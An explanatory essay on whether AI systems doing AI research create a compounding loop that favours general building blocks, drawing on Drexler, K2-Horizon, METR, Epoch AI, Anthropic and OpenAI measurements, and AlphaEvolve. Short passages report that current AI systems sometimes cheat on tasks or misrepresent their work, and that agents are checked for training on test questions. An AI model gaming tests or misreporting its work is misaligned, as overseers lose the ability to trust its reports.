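# AI systems doing AI research: does the feedback loop work, and does it make general building blocks more valuable?

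## What is recursive technological improvement, and what is a general building block?

Recursive technological improvement is a process in which AI systems do AI research, the research yields better components for making AI systems, and those components improve the systems that do the next round of research. AI research here means all the work of making better AI systems: ideas, code, experiments, data, training and evaluation. The fullest statement of the idea is the engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler was arguing against the statistician I. J. Good's older picture, in which one very intelligent machine designs a still more intelligent one. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the report, drew from it the further claim that developers get poor returns from building one system to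 do every task, and good returns from building general components that many systems share.

That claim depends on what the components are and where they come from, so we start with how people make AI models today.

### How developers make a model today

*K2-Horizon* (2026) documents the process more fully than most developers' reports do. It describes six language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. The smallest can run on a phone, and the largest has about 379 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The team released the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models.

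Work on a model begins with an architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that turns input text into a prediction. The K2 team borrowed most of theirs. The overall design is the Transformer, introduced in 2017, which processes each word using information from the words before it, a step called attention. The team added other groups' methods for marking word positions and for saving memory during attention. For three of the six models, they copied the depth, width and number of attention heads from Qwen3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The two largest models follow a design from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, that splits layers into many small "experts" and uses only a few of them at a time. As a result, the flagship uses only about 24 billion of its parameters for any one word.

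Next comes pretraining, which gives the model most of its knowledge. The training program shows the model some text, has it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The flagship trained on 15.1 trillion tokens this way. Roughly 10 trillion tokens of the team's pretraining data are synthetic, meaning that AI models wrote or reworked the text, so even an ordinary project already has a modest feedback loop in which older models help train new ones. A shorter stage called mid-training follows, using about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data. It also increases how much text the model can handle at once, from about 8,000 tokens to about 512,000.

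Post-training then improves the model at particular kinds of work. The K2 team made five copies of the flagship and trained each further in one field, such as search or scientific reasoning. A copy acts in a simulated setting, a checking program scores the result, and the training program adjusts the parameters to favour behaviour that scored well. The team merged the five copies back into one model, which takes a few minutes, and then used worked demonstrations to fix weaknesses found in testing. Evaluation continues throughout. Deployment requires more engineering to compress the model, speed up its answers and check its safety.

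Research enters wherever somebody has to choose. Pretraining uses most of the compute (the computing hardware and time), so a team can't run it ten times and keep the best result. The K2 team settled its main choices beforehand on small models. To set the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, they trained models of several sizes and found that the best rate fell roughly with the square root of model size:

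$$\eta_{\text{best}} \propto N^{-1/2}$$

Here η is the learning rate and N is the number of parameters used for each token, excluding the input and output tables. Quadrupling the parameters halves the learning rate. The team followed this rule closely for the flagship model. Scaling from the rate for their 3.7-billion-parameter model gives about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, and they used 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

The results for batch size (how much text the program processes between adjustments) were less clear. At three small model sizes, halving the batch lowered the error on training text by 2.7% to 5.1%. On text held back from training, the error fell by 1.1% at one size and 0.4% at another, and rose by 0.1% at the third. The team halved the flagship's batch anyway, and much AI research similarly involves making expensive decisions based on small, noisy results.

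Other developers have tried to make such bets better informed. *Olmo 3* (2025), another fully open model project, includes a collection of tests built to guide decisions during base training, plus a sample of 150 billion pretraining tokens so that groups with little compute can experiment too. However, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that a base model's scores did not reliably predict its scores after post-training, and the team ended up comparing its options by giving each a short, fixed round of further training.

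*When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research proper (deciding what to try and interpreting the results). Both are AI research in the broad sense. Anthropic also argues that big ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart, and that in between people mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. The K2 team's working methods fit that description, and their list of borrowed parts shows that this routine work depends on ideas from elsewhere.

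### Drexler's model of automated research

Drexler observes that AI systems come out of research and development, which consists of tasks. He argues that advances in AI will let people gradually automate and speed up all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on the first step, that AI will reach every human task. Drexler calls this step a hypothesis, and anyone who doubts it can doubt the conclusion to the same degree. The argument also leaves open how fast AI will improve and in what order it will reach tasks. Drexler counts this as a strength because the model doesn't need to forecast which task goes first. But it also means that the model alone can't distinguish gradual improvement over fifty years from explosive improvement in one.

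Drexler separates two kinds of work. Basic research makes components: algorithms, architectures, training methods, research tools. Application developers take these fairly generic parts, combine them with resources that already exist, train the result on examples and a measure of success specific to the task, and revise it until it works. What comes out is a service, an AI system that does a bounded task for a user. (The user may be another program; Drexler borrows the word from software engineering, where one program often serves another.)

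Drexler's favourite example is translation. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 talk with the same title as the later report, he described a translation system as a mathematical function that turns one string of characters into another. This task is narrow, but it can require broad knowledge. Translating a chemistry textbook well, for example, takes some knowledge of chemistry.

Machines can take over either kind of work piece by piece. In 2019 Drexler pointed to existing programs that searched for better network architectures, rules for adjusting parameters, and training settings. People still had to define the range of options for each search, and Drexler expected deeper innovations to depend on human insight for some time. He thought that even narrow searches would shorten the time between a person's idea and a tested component, and that people would gradually move from writing the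 code to describing the task and judging the result.

AI research forms a feedback loop because it produces its own research tools. The same process produces both systems that build AI and applications such as translation systems. A better training method improves both, but only the systems that build AI contribute to further research. Because applications are outside the loop, Drexler thinks that careful human oversight of them need not slow basic research.

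### Good's machine, and why Drexler finds no "self" in the loop

Good (1965) gave an older, simpler picture in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. In the passage Drexler quotes, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

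Good's definition covers more abilities than are necessary for his argument. A machine that was good at designing machines could start the intelligence explosion even if it were bad at poetry and diplomacy. Drexler divides the design skill itself into loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for architectures and laying out chips. None of these jobs requires competence at everything, so different tools can do them. Progress can then speed up before any machine meets Good's definition, because each automated job speeds up the others a little.

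On this view, the common stock of techniques improves, rather than any single system improving itself. Drexler called this stock the "technology base" in his talk. For example, one program finds a better rule for adjusting parameters, a team trains a language model with it, and the language model writes faster code for a third system that designs architectures. Each is a finished piece of software while it does its job. In the borderline case where a system's new code automatically replaces its old code, Drexler allows that people may naturally call that self-modification. But he expects developers to get better results by pooling data from many copies of a system and building the upgrade centrally. That is a claim about engineering practice, so different technology could overturn it.

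Anthropic's use of the term is closer to Good's. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that no one has achieved this yet. Since 2019, it has become possible for a single language model to write code, run experiments and review results, jobs that Drexler had assigned to separate tools. Drexler responds to this change in a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, where he grants that language models serve as powerful general interfaces to other tools. He still holds that it doesn't matter how general any one tool is, since coordinating tools is just another task.

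That seems right about the mechanism, but it doesn't seem to fully consider who gets the results. If a company privately uses its model to design its next one, the feedback loop works, but nobody outside the company gets a component from it.

### What counts as a building block

A building block is a component or method that many AI systems can reuse. Drexler mostly describes building blocks by example, which leaves no way to rule out a candidate. To qualify, a candidate should work across tasks, at larger scale, and in other people's systems.

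A general building block has to work across tasks. This excludes tricks that fit only one benchmark, such as a change that raises scores on a single maths exam and on nothing else.

Scale matters because researchers discover most things on small models and need them to work on large ones. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* tests a mid-training recipe on two Nemotron models of different sizes. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real bugs in open-source software, the smaller model rose from 60.7 to 64.5 and the larger from 72.9 to 74.3, in each case after identical further training. The gain looks smaller on the larger model, but that model also had fewer mid-training tokens (280 billion against 500 billion) and less room to improve. On DeepSWE, a harder test with longer tasks, the larger model rose from 11.7 to 15.7. So the recipe works at both sizes,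 at least within one family of models, though two sizes are weak evidence for any broader claim.

The remaining test is use in other people's systems, which can reveal a hidden dependence on one team's data or code. The parts that the K2 team borrowed pass, because the team is itself using methods developed elsewhere. One of the team's own inventions, "mixture-of-value attention", has not yet passed. In ordinary attention, a single calculation produces the information (the "value") that each token passes on to later tokens. The new method replaces that calculation with 64 alternatives and picks four for each token. *K2-Horizon* shows that a model using the method scored only 1.2 to 3.7 points below a conventional model on four standard benchmarks, with about a seventh as many parameters in use. But the model also uses the older expert-splitting technique in its other layers, which probably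 accounts for much of the saving. The team used the new method at only one size and left it out of the flagship model. It is promising and may well turn out to be a building block, but so far it is part of only one model.

Candidates come in several kinds, and what they leave for the next user to do differs a lot.

| Kind | Examples | What a new user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | an architecture, a learning-rate rule, a mid-training recipe | train a model with it |
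| Low-level code | FlashAttention, a program that speeds up attention on graphics chips | have suitable chips and a compatible architecture |
| Pretrained models | the K2-Horizon and Qwen3 base models | adapt the model to the task and pay to run it |
| Data and training environments | text collections, simulated users, sandboxes with automatic checks | train on it, and keep the test questions out |

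A method costs almost nothing to copy but can cost millions to use, whereas a pretrained model is cheap to use because its maker has already paid for the training. Building blocks also have to work with each other. Mixture-of-value attention changes only how a model calculates each value, not the attention calculation itself, so existing fast programs such as FlashAttention still work with it. A cleverer method that was incompatible with those programs might have been less valuable.

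Prompts, the written instructions that users give to a finished model, are harder to classify. Most are too specific to be general building blocks. For example, a page of instructions tuned to make one model handle one company's invoices has no use elsewhere. But a very general prompt, such as an instruction to reason step by step before answering, can help many models with many problems, so it works much like a method.

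A base model that a hospital group has trained further on medical records is reusable but not general. Other developers could build triage, billing and discharge-letter tools on top of it, but it is useless for most tasks. To test the claim that *general* blocks gain value, we need to compare them with specialised blocks like this one.

A grading program scores a model's attempts during post-training and never appears in the finished product. A grader that checks the answer to a single puzzle has little use elsewhere. But one that can run the tests of any software project, or check any formal proof, can help train hundreds of different models and is as general as anything in the table.

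### One improvement, followed through

An invented example shows how a building block can carry over to new settings. Suppose that a research agent, an AI system that plans and runs experiments, tries 300 changes to a training program on a small model, and one of them reaches the usual quality with 10% less compute. At this point, the saving has been shown only on that model. The method passes all three tests once the agent finds the same saving with different data and on a model twenty times the size, and another laboratory finds it using its own code.

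A developer now uses it to pretrain a base model on a budget of $100 million. The developer could save $10 million, but with competitors, it is more likely to spend the full budget. That buys the equivalent of about $111 million of old-style training (1/0.9 is about 1.11), so the base model comes out slightly better.

A translation company builds its service on that base model. The new method makes training cheaper but doesn't reduce the cost of running a finished model, which may well be the company's larger expense. So the company gains if the better base model translates better, or if the method also cuts the cost of its own fine-tuning (the further training that adapts a base model to a task). If customers already can't tell its translations from a professional's, the gain may be close to nothing.

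The research agent can also switch to the improved base model, which may help it choose better experiments. Much of its work is training small models, and each now takes 10% less compute, so it can run 11% more experiments on the same hardware.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how hard the next discovery is. Assuming the choice of experiments doesn't improve, the next 10% saving arrives sooner if it takes as many experiments as the last one. If it takes about 11% more, the extra experiments cancel the saving and the pace stays the same. If it takes more than that, the loop slows down, even though every method was a real improvement. The total gain also depends on whether the savings stack. Ten independent savings of 10% leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original compute, nearly a threefold gain, while ten methods that all remove the same 10% leave 90%.

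### Shah's distinction and the argument in five premises

Shah's remark came in a discussion of his summary. Another reader had understood Drexler's model to predict that general services give poor returns compared with specialised ones. Shah replied that this depends on what "general" means. A system with a broad understanding of the world that is used only for surgery will probably do worse than one designed for surgery, so generality in that sense gives poor returns. But a general method can beat a hand-built one within a specialised service. Google Translate only translates, and its neural networks, trained directly on the whole task, replaced systems that first worked out the grammatical structure of each sentence.

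Shah therefore concluded that the model implies poor returns from task-general systems, meaning single systems that do almost any task themselves, but does not imply the same about general building blocks. He thought the model requires such blocks, because its premise is that AI systems do AI research, which produces better blocks, which improve all the other services.

This claim is Shah's reading and may not match Drexler's own view, since Shah warned that the two of them probably disagree about how much generality matters. Shah also didn't accept the half about task-general systems. In his summary, he expected a single general agent, once someone could build one, to outperform a collection of services at most tasks, on the grounds that training one system on a whole problem has repeatedly worked better in deep learning than assembling a system from parts.

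Language models have since blurred Shah's distinction between task-general systems and building blocks. *K2-Horizon* presents its 7-billion-parameter model both as a local assistant and as a base for others to fine-tune, so the same model is a task-general system to one user and a building block to another. The distinction now describes how a model is used, and the economic question is which use brings in the value.

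Put together, Drexler's model and Shah's remark make an argument with five premises:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. That research yields building blocks that other systems can reuse.
3. The gains compound, because better blocks improve the systems that do the next round of research.
4. This raises the value of general building blocks compared with specialised ones.
5. Every downstream service, meaning every service built on those blocks, gets better as a result.

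One premise can be false while the others are true. AI systems might do a lot of research without producing anything reusable, because the results fit only one company's code. Gains might also arrive steadily without compounding, and general building blocks could still be a good investment. "Every service" is also a stronger claim than an investor in building blocks needs, because improving most of the large services would be enough.

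The least obvious of the five steps is that compounding gains make general building blocks more valuable. Automated research also makes specialised components cheaper to build. If an AI system could design and train a custom model for each task in an afternoon, developers would have less reason to share a general one. The premise holds only if automated research helps general blocks more than specialised ones, which the feedback loop does not guarantee.

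## How much of AI research can AI systems do on their own?

The argument's first premise, that AI systems can do AI research, is true of some stages of the work as of December 2026. AI systems write most of the code at the companies that build them. They can also run an experiment and keep improving it once someone supplies a goal and a way to score the results. They are much weaker at choosing goals and judging whether a result is meaningful.

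The AI researchers interviewed in *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected this order. They thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

### Stages of research and levels of automation

A research project involves choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, running and debugging it, interpreting the results, and deciding what to do next. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, divides the work more finely, into more than sixty tasks in six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate). The "run" category, for example, includes monitoring a training run and getting it back on course when something goes wrong. Epoch AI also proposed a scale for how far AI has automated each task.

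| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing useful | everything |
| 1: marginal | occasional lookups or polishing | the work, much as before |
| 2: assists | speeds up parts of the task | drive the work and review all of it |
| 3: collaborates | large pieces, under close direction | make the decisions and join the pieces |
| 4: leads | most of the task, from a high-level request | supervise, correct the course, approve the output |
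| 5: autonomous | the whole task | little or nothing |

Epoch AI calls its ratings subjective and warns that future AI systems may do research in ways that a list of human tasks doesn't cover. Even so, OpenAI has used the categories, and Anthropic has used the scale, to report on their own research.

### Writing code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic counted the merged lines that its records attribute to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the records miss some of Claude's lines and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that ordinary programs generated. But merged code excludes many of the scripts that researchers write for a single experiment and then throw away. Anthropic's leaders have estimated the share at 90% or more with scripts and experimental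 code included.

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026, it asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

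When AI writes a large share of a project's code, it does a much smaller share of the research, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including 30 that a researcher spends writing code. If AI writes 80% of that code instantly, the project still takes 76 hours, so it goes about 1.3 times as fast. If AI writes all of it, the project takes 70 hours. Some of the time saved then goes to other tasks, such as reading the new code. Anthropic has already found that human code review has become a bottleneck.

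Lines of code also take different amounts of thought, which can range from weeks for a one-line change to the learning rate to hardly any for a thousand lines of plotting code. When code becomes easier to produce, people ask for more of the kind that needs little thought. A contributor to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably become less than twice as productive, because so much of the extra code would have very little value. Models have improved a lot since then, so the estimate may be out of date, but the reasoning still applies.

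A calculation based on hours saved on existing projects leaves out work that people wouldn't have taken on without AI. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years, so in practice nobody would have done it.

### Running and debugging experiments

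Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model being tested rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. These speedups depend heavily on how slow the starting code was, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that a real training run would become 52 times faster. Comparing the models with each other is more informative because they all started from the same code.

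Models have also become good at repeating other people's experiments. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and scored near the maximum fifteen months later.

Debugging is harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from 41 real bugs in the company's own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In a few of the tasks, the model has to find misbehaviour in another model, or a faulty training environment, without any hint about what to look for. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of 41. This was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below the score OpenAI had set as a sign of "High" capability for AI self-improvement.

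The nine failures are more serious than they may seem, because an undetected bug can ruin every experiment that follows it. The test also includes only problems that OpenAI's researchers had solved, so it doesn't measure whether AI systems can find bugs that the researchers missed. This favors the researchers in any comparison with AI systems.

Evidence from daily work agrees with the tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of its main technical support channels, and that one team has stopped holding help sessions. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the system with very little explanation. Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours, where a person would normally have needed two or three days. These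 anecdotes show what is possible, but companies have little reason to publish cases where an agent made no progress.

### How long a task AI systems can finish

METR measures more broadly how long a task a model can complete. It hires programmers to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. For example, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, a person takes about eight hours to write custom code for graphics chips that speeds up a program for testing trading strategies. METR then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

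According to Anthropic, the time horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The doubling time has shortened from about seven months to about four. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

A model with a 12-hour time horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours, and those tasks come with clear instructions and a definite way to check the answer. So a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace a researcher for 12 hours. Epoch AI points out that fine-tuning a small language model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

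Harder tests are also in short supply. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 argument that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. These well-informed people may give a better answer than a benchmark that every model passes, but they are a small group judging their employer's product.

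### Designing experiments towards a fixed score

Agents can also design experiments if someone has defined what counts as success. PostTrainBench tests this on post-training. OpenAI runs a shortened version in which an agent gets a small base model, one powerful graphics chip, internet access and five hours (the full test allows ten). The agent must raise the model's score on one benchmark, choosing the training data, method and settings itself. The shortened version combines three base models with four benchmarks, which cover school maths, competition maths, programming and software tool use.

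The agent's score is the share it closes of the gap between the base model and a reference model, which is a version already trained to follow instructions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{S_{\text{trial}} - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{reference}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

Here each S is a benchmark result, and OpenAI limits the score to between 0 and 1. If the base model gets 10% of questions right, the reference model 60% and the agent's version 35%, the agent scores 0.5. An AI judge checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives the agent a zero if it finds any.

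Matching the reference model is less impressive than it sounds, because the reference model has to handle many kinds of requests, while the agent can spend all five hours on a single benchmark. An agent could therefore get a perfect score with a recipe that is useless for anything else.

In a related pretraining test, NanoGPT, the agent gets one chip and tries to train a small language model to a set quality as quickly as possible. Its score is the percentage of the original training time that it eliminates. The best human solution scores 72.38%. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that success on such a small setup doesn't show that an agent can design and run pretraining at the largest scale, where a mistake costs far more.

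In April 2026, Anthropic tried a more open-ended problem with a system called an automated weak-to-strong researcher. The problem was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters if people will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Several Claude agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing their findings. Anthropic again measured how much of a gap was closed, this time between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers.

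Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, or about $22 an hour.

This is probably the best evidence so far that AI systems can do research rather than just assist with it, but the comparison with people isn't even. Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, so the agents had about ten times as long. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. When scoring is quick and automatic, agents can make up for weaker judgement by trying many things, but some of what they find will work only in the setup where they tried it. In practice, somebody else still has to find out which results work at full scale, which is the expensive part.

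### Choosing questions and judging results

Evidence about the remaining stages is thinner, because it's hard to score a choice of question. Anthropic tried to do this using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction that they later corrected, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge picked the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

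The researcher had chosen badly in those moments. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

We can combine the two results to ask when a model's choices would be as good as the researcher's overall. Let p be the share of a researcher's choices that are detours like those in the first set, and treat all the others as strong choices. The model then wins half the time when

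$$0.64\,p + 0.20\,(1 - p) = 0.5$$

which gives p ≈ 0.68. So the model would match the researcher only if about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were detours. That seems unlikely for competent people, although the calculation is rough because most real choices fall somewhere between the two sets. A model could still be very useful as a second opinion at the moments when a researcher is stuck.

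*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which AI systems were sometimes more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Such predictions are part of choosing a research question, but someone still has to supply the list of ideas.

According to OpenAI's records, its researchers seldom hand over such decisions. OpenAI sorted the text its coding agents produced into Epoch AI's categories. Use grew in every category between January and August 2026, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. Volume of text is a poor measure here, since a decision to abandon a project may take only a few words. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

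### Whole projects

The tests so far cover parts of a project, but at least one system has attempted the whole thing.

In March 2026, *Nature* published an account of a pipeline that generates research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Chan and colleagues note that one of its papers passed peer review at a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The other two papers the team submitted didn't pass. Workshops generally have a lower bar than the main conference and often welcome small or preliminary findings. The result shows that the pipeline could get through every stage without a person carrying the work from one to the next, but it is weaker evidence that the research was worth doing.

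Matching good human research is a harder standard. In Epoch AI's October 2026 test, two models failed to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed.

### Figures for whole companies

Companies have tried to sum up AI's contribution to research in single numbers. The most quoted comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which reports that Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research work by August, up from 1% in March.

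IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the work on Epoch AI's scale, with "leading" defined as level 4. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

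Chan and colleagues describe the 26% as work that AI "autonomously completed with only high-level human supervision". That is a little strong, since at level 4 people still correct the course and approve the output. The jump from 1% to 26% also doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as capable at research. The figure counts only tasks that have reached level 4, so if a large amount of work sits just below that line, a modest improvement in the models can push much of it over within a few months. And because Claude did the rating, any tendency to misjudge its own contribution would raise or lower the result.

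OpenAI measures its agents' effort in workdays, by adding up the time they spend running and dividing by eight hours. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

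These figures measure input, so ten agents trying the same fix count as ten, even if none succeeds. "Researcher" here also includes people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Spending can rise because staff switch to a more expensive model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, guesses that the steep rise in spending from late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

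Outsiders can check little of this. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

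### What "on their own" would have to mean

An agent can work for ten hours without human input and still depend on people. They may have picked the problem, written the scoring program and thrown away the agent's previous nine attempts. To know how autonomous the agent is, we need to know what would have happened without their help.

OpenAI's data show that its agents became more successful at tasks of most lengths between January and July 2026. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the success rate measures what agents can do with human help.

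A little supervision can make a long project much more likely to succeed. Suppose a project has ten steps, an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result. Without checking, the project succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If a person catches and fixes half the mistakes, each step is 95% reliable and the project succeeds about 60% of the time. The person might spend only an hour on this, and a log of the work would show the agent doing nearly all of it.

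The strongest version of the first premise would require an AI system to take a broad aim, such as cheaper pretraining, and choose the questions, run the experiments, notice its own mistakes and produce results that pass an outside check, all without human intervention. No system had demonstrated this by December 2026. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

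A weaker version of the feedback loop requires only that better AI systems make research more productive while people still choose the aims and approve the results. The evidence supports this version well, and Drexler's model requires no more than this at the start, since he expected people to move gradually from writing code to describing tasks and judging results. But the pace still depends partly on how quickly people can judge those results. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so skipping the checks isn't yet a safe way to save time.

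AI agents can already do most research on low-level programs by themselves, because they can easily check whether a program passes its tests and runs faster. Checking whether a new training method will still work on a model a hundred times larger is much harder. It may take a training run costing millions of dollars, and a person still decides whether to pay for it.

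## Has research done by AI produced building blocks that others can reuse?

By December 2026, research done by AI had produced a few building blocks that others can reuse. One is a learning rule for game-playing agents, which an automated search discovered and anyone can download. Another is training data written by language models, which developers now use in enormous quantities. Most of what language-model agents have discovered about building AI is narrower, mainly small savings in one organisation's code, though some of those savings are worth a lot of money.

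A building block should work across tasks, at larger scale and in other people's systems. The main cases do quite differently on these tests.

| Result | Other tasks | Larger scale | Other people's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's rule for placing jobs on machines | works on new workloads | yes, in all of Google's data centres | unproven; made for Google's workloads |
| AlphaEvolve's rule for splitting up matrix calculations | works on new matrix shapes | yes, in Gemini training | unproven; made for Google's chips |
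| DiscoRL, a learning rule for agents | yes, in unfamiliar games | yes, with larger agents | yes, with uneven results |
| About 20 changes found by autoresearch | unproven | yes, on a model twice as deep | unproven |
| Model-written training data | yes | yes, trillions of tokens | yes |

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that a person first supplies a starting program, with markers around the parts that may change. It can be crude as long as it runs. The person also supplies a grader, a second program that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats a cycle:

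1. It picks an earlier program from a database, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt, along with their scores and any background the user has provided.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code.
4. The system applies the changes, and the grader runs and scores the new program.
5. Promising programs go into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

Two Gemini models write the changes. The faster one proposes many, and the stronger one occasionally proposes better ones. The database keeps a variety of programs, not just the top scorer, because a program with a middling score may contain an idea that a later one needs.

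Most proposals are bad, so the grader can start with quick, easy tests and save the compute-heavy ones for programs that pass. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve to search for better ways to decide what a language model discards from its working memory. In a run of 1,500 rounds, about 12% of the proposals survived the grading, and rejecting the rest early cut the compute about eightfold.

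AlphaEvolve's language model can be wrong most of the time, provided that the grader is right. Because the system relies on the grader, it is limited to problems that a program can grade, and defining the problem can take a lot of human work. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that most of the team's mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used the system, found that they spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions.

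Novikov and colleagues also ran a version with only a small language model, and it did worse. This is modest evidence that better base models lead to better discoveries, which the feedback loop requires.

### What AlphaEvolve found for Google

A program called Borg decides which machine in Google's data centres gets each job. A bad choice strands resources, because a machine with free processors but no free memory can't take another job. AlphaEvolve found a short formula that scores each machine for a given job. If the job would take a share c of the machine's free processing power and a share m of its free memory, then

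$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Other things being equal, Borg picks the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more than 2 when they differ, so the formula favours machines where the job uses both resources evenly.

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 40 processors and 10 gigabytes free, c is 0.1, m is 0.8 and the score is about −9. Borg chooses the first machine because its score is higher. On the second machine, the job would have left 36 processors free but only 2 gigabytes of memory.

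Google tested the formula on workloads that the search hadn't seen, then installed it throughout its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Few research results are tested this thoroughly at full scale. But the search fitted the formula to Google's jobs and machines, so another company would have to retest it or rerun the search on its own systems.

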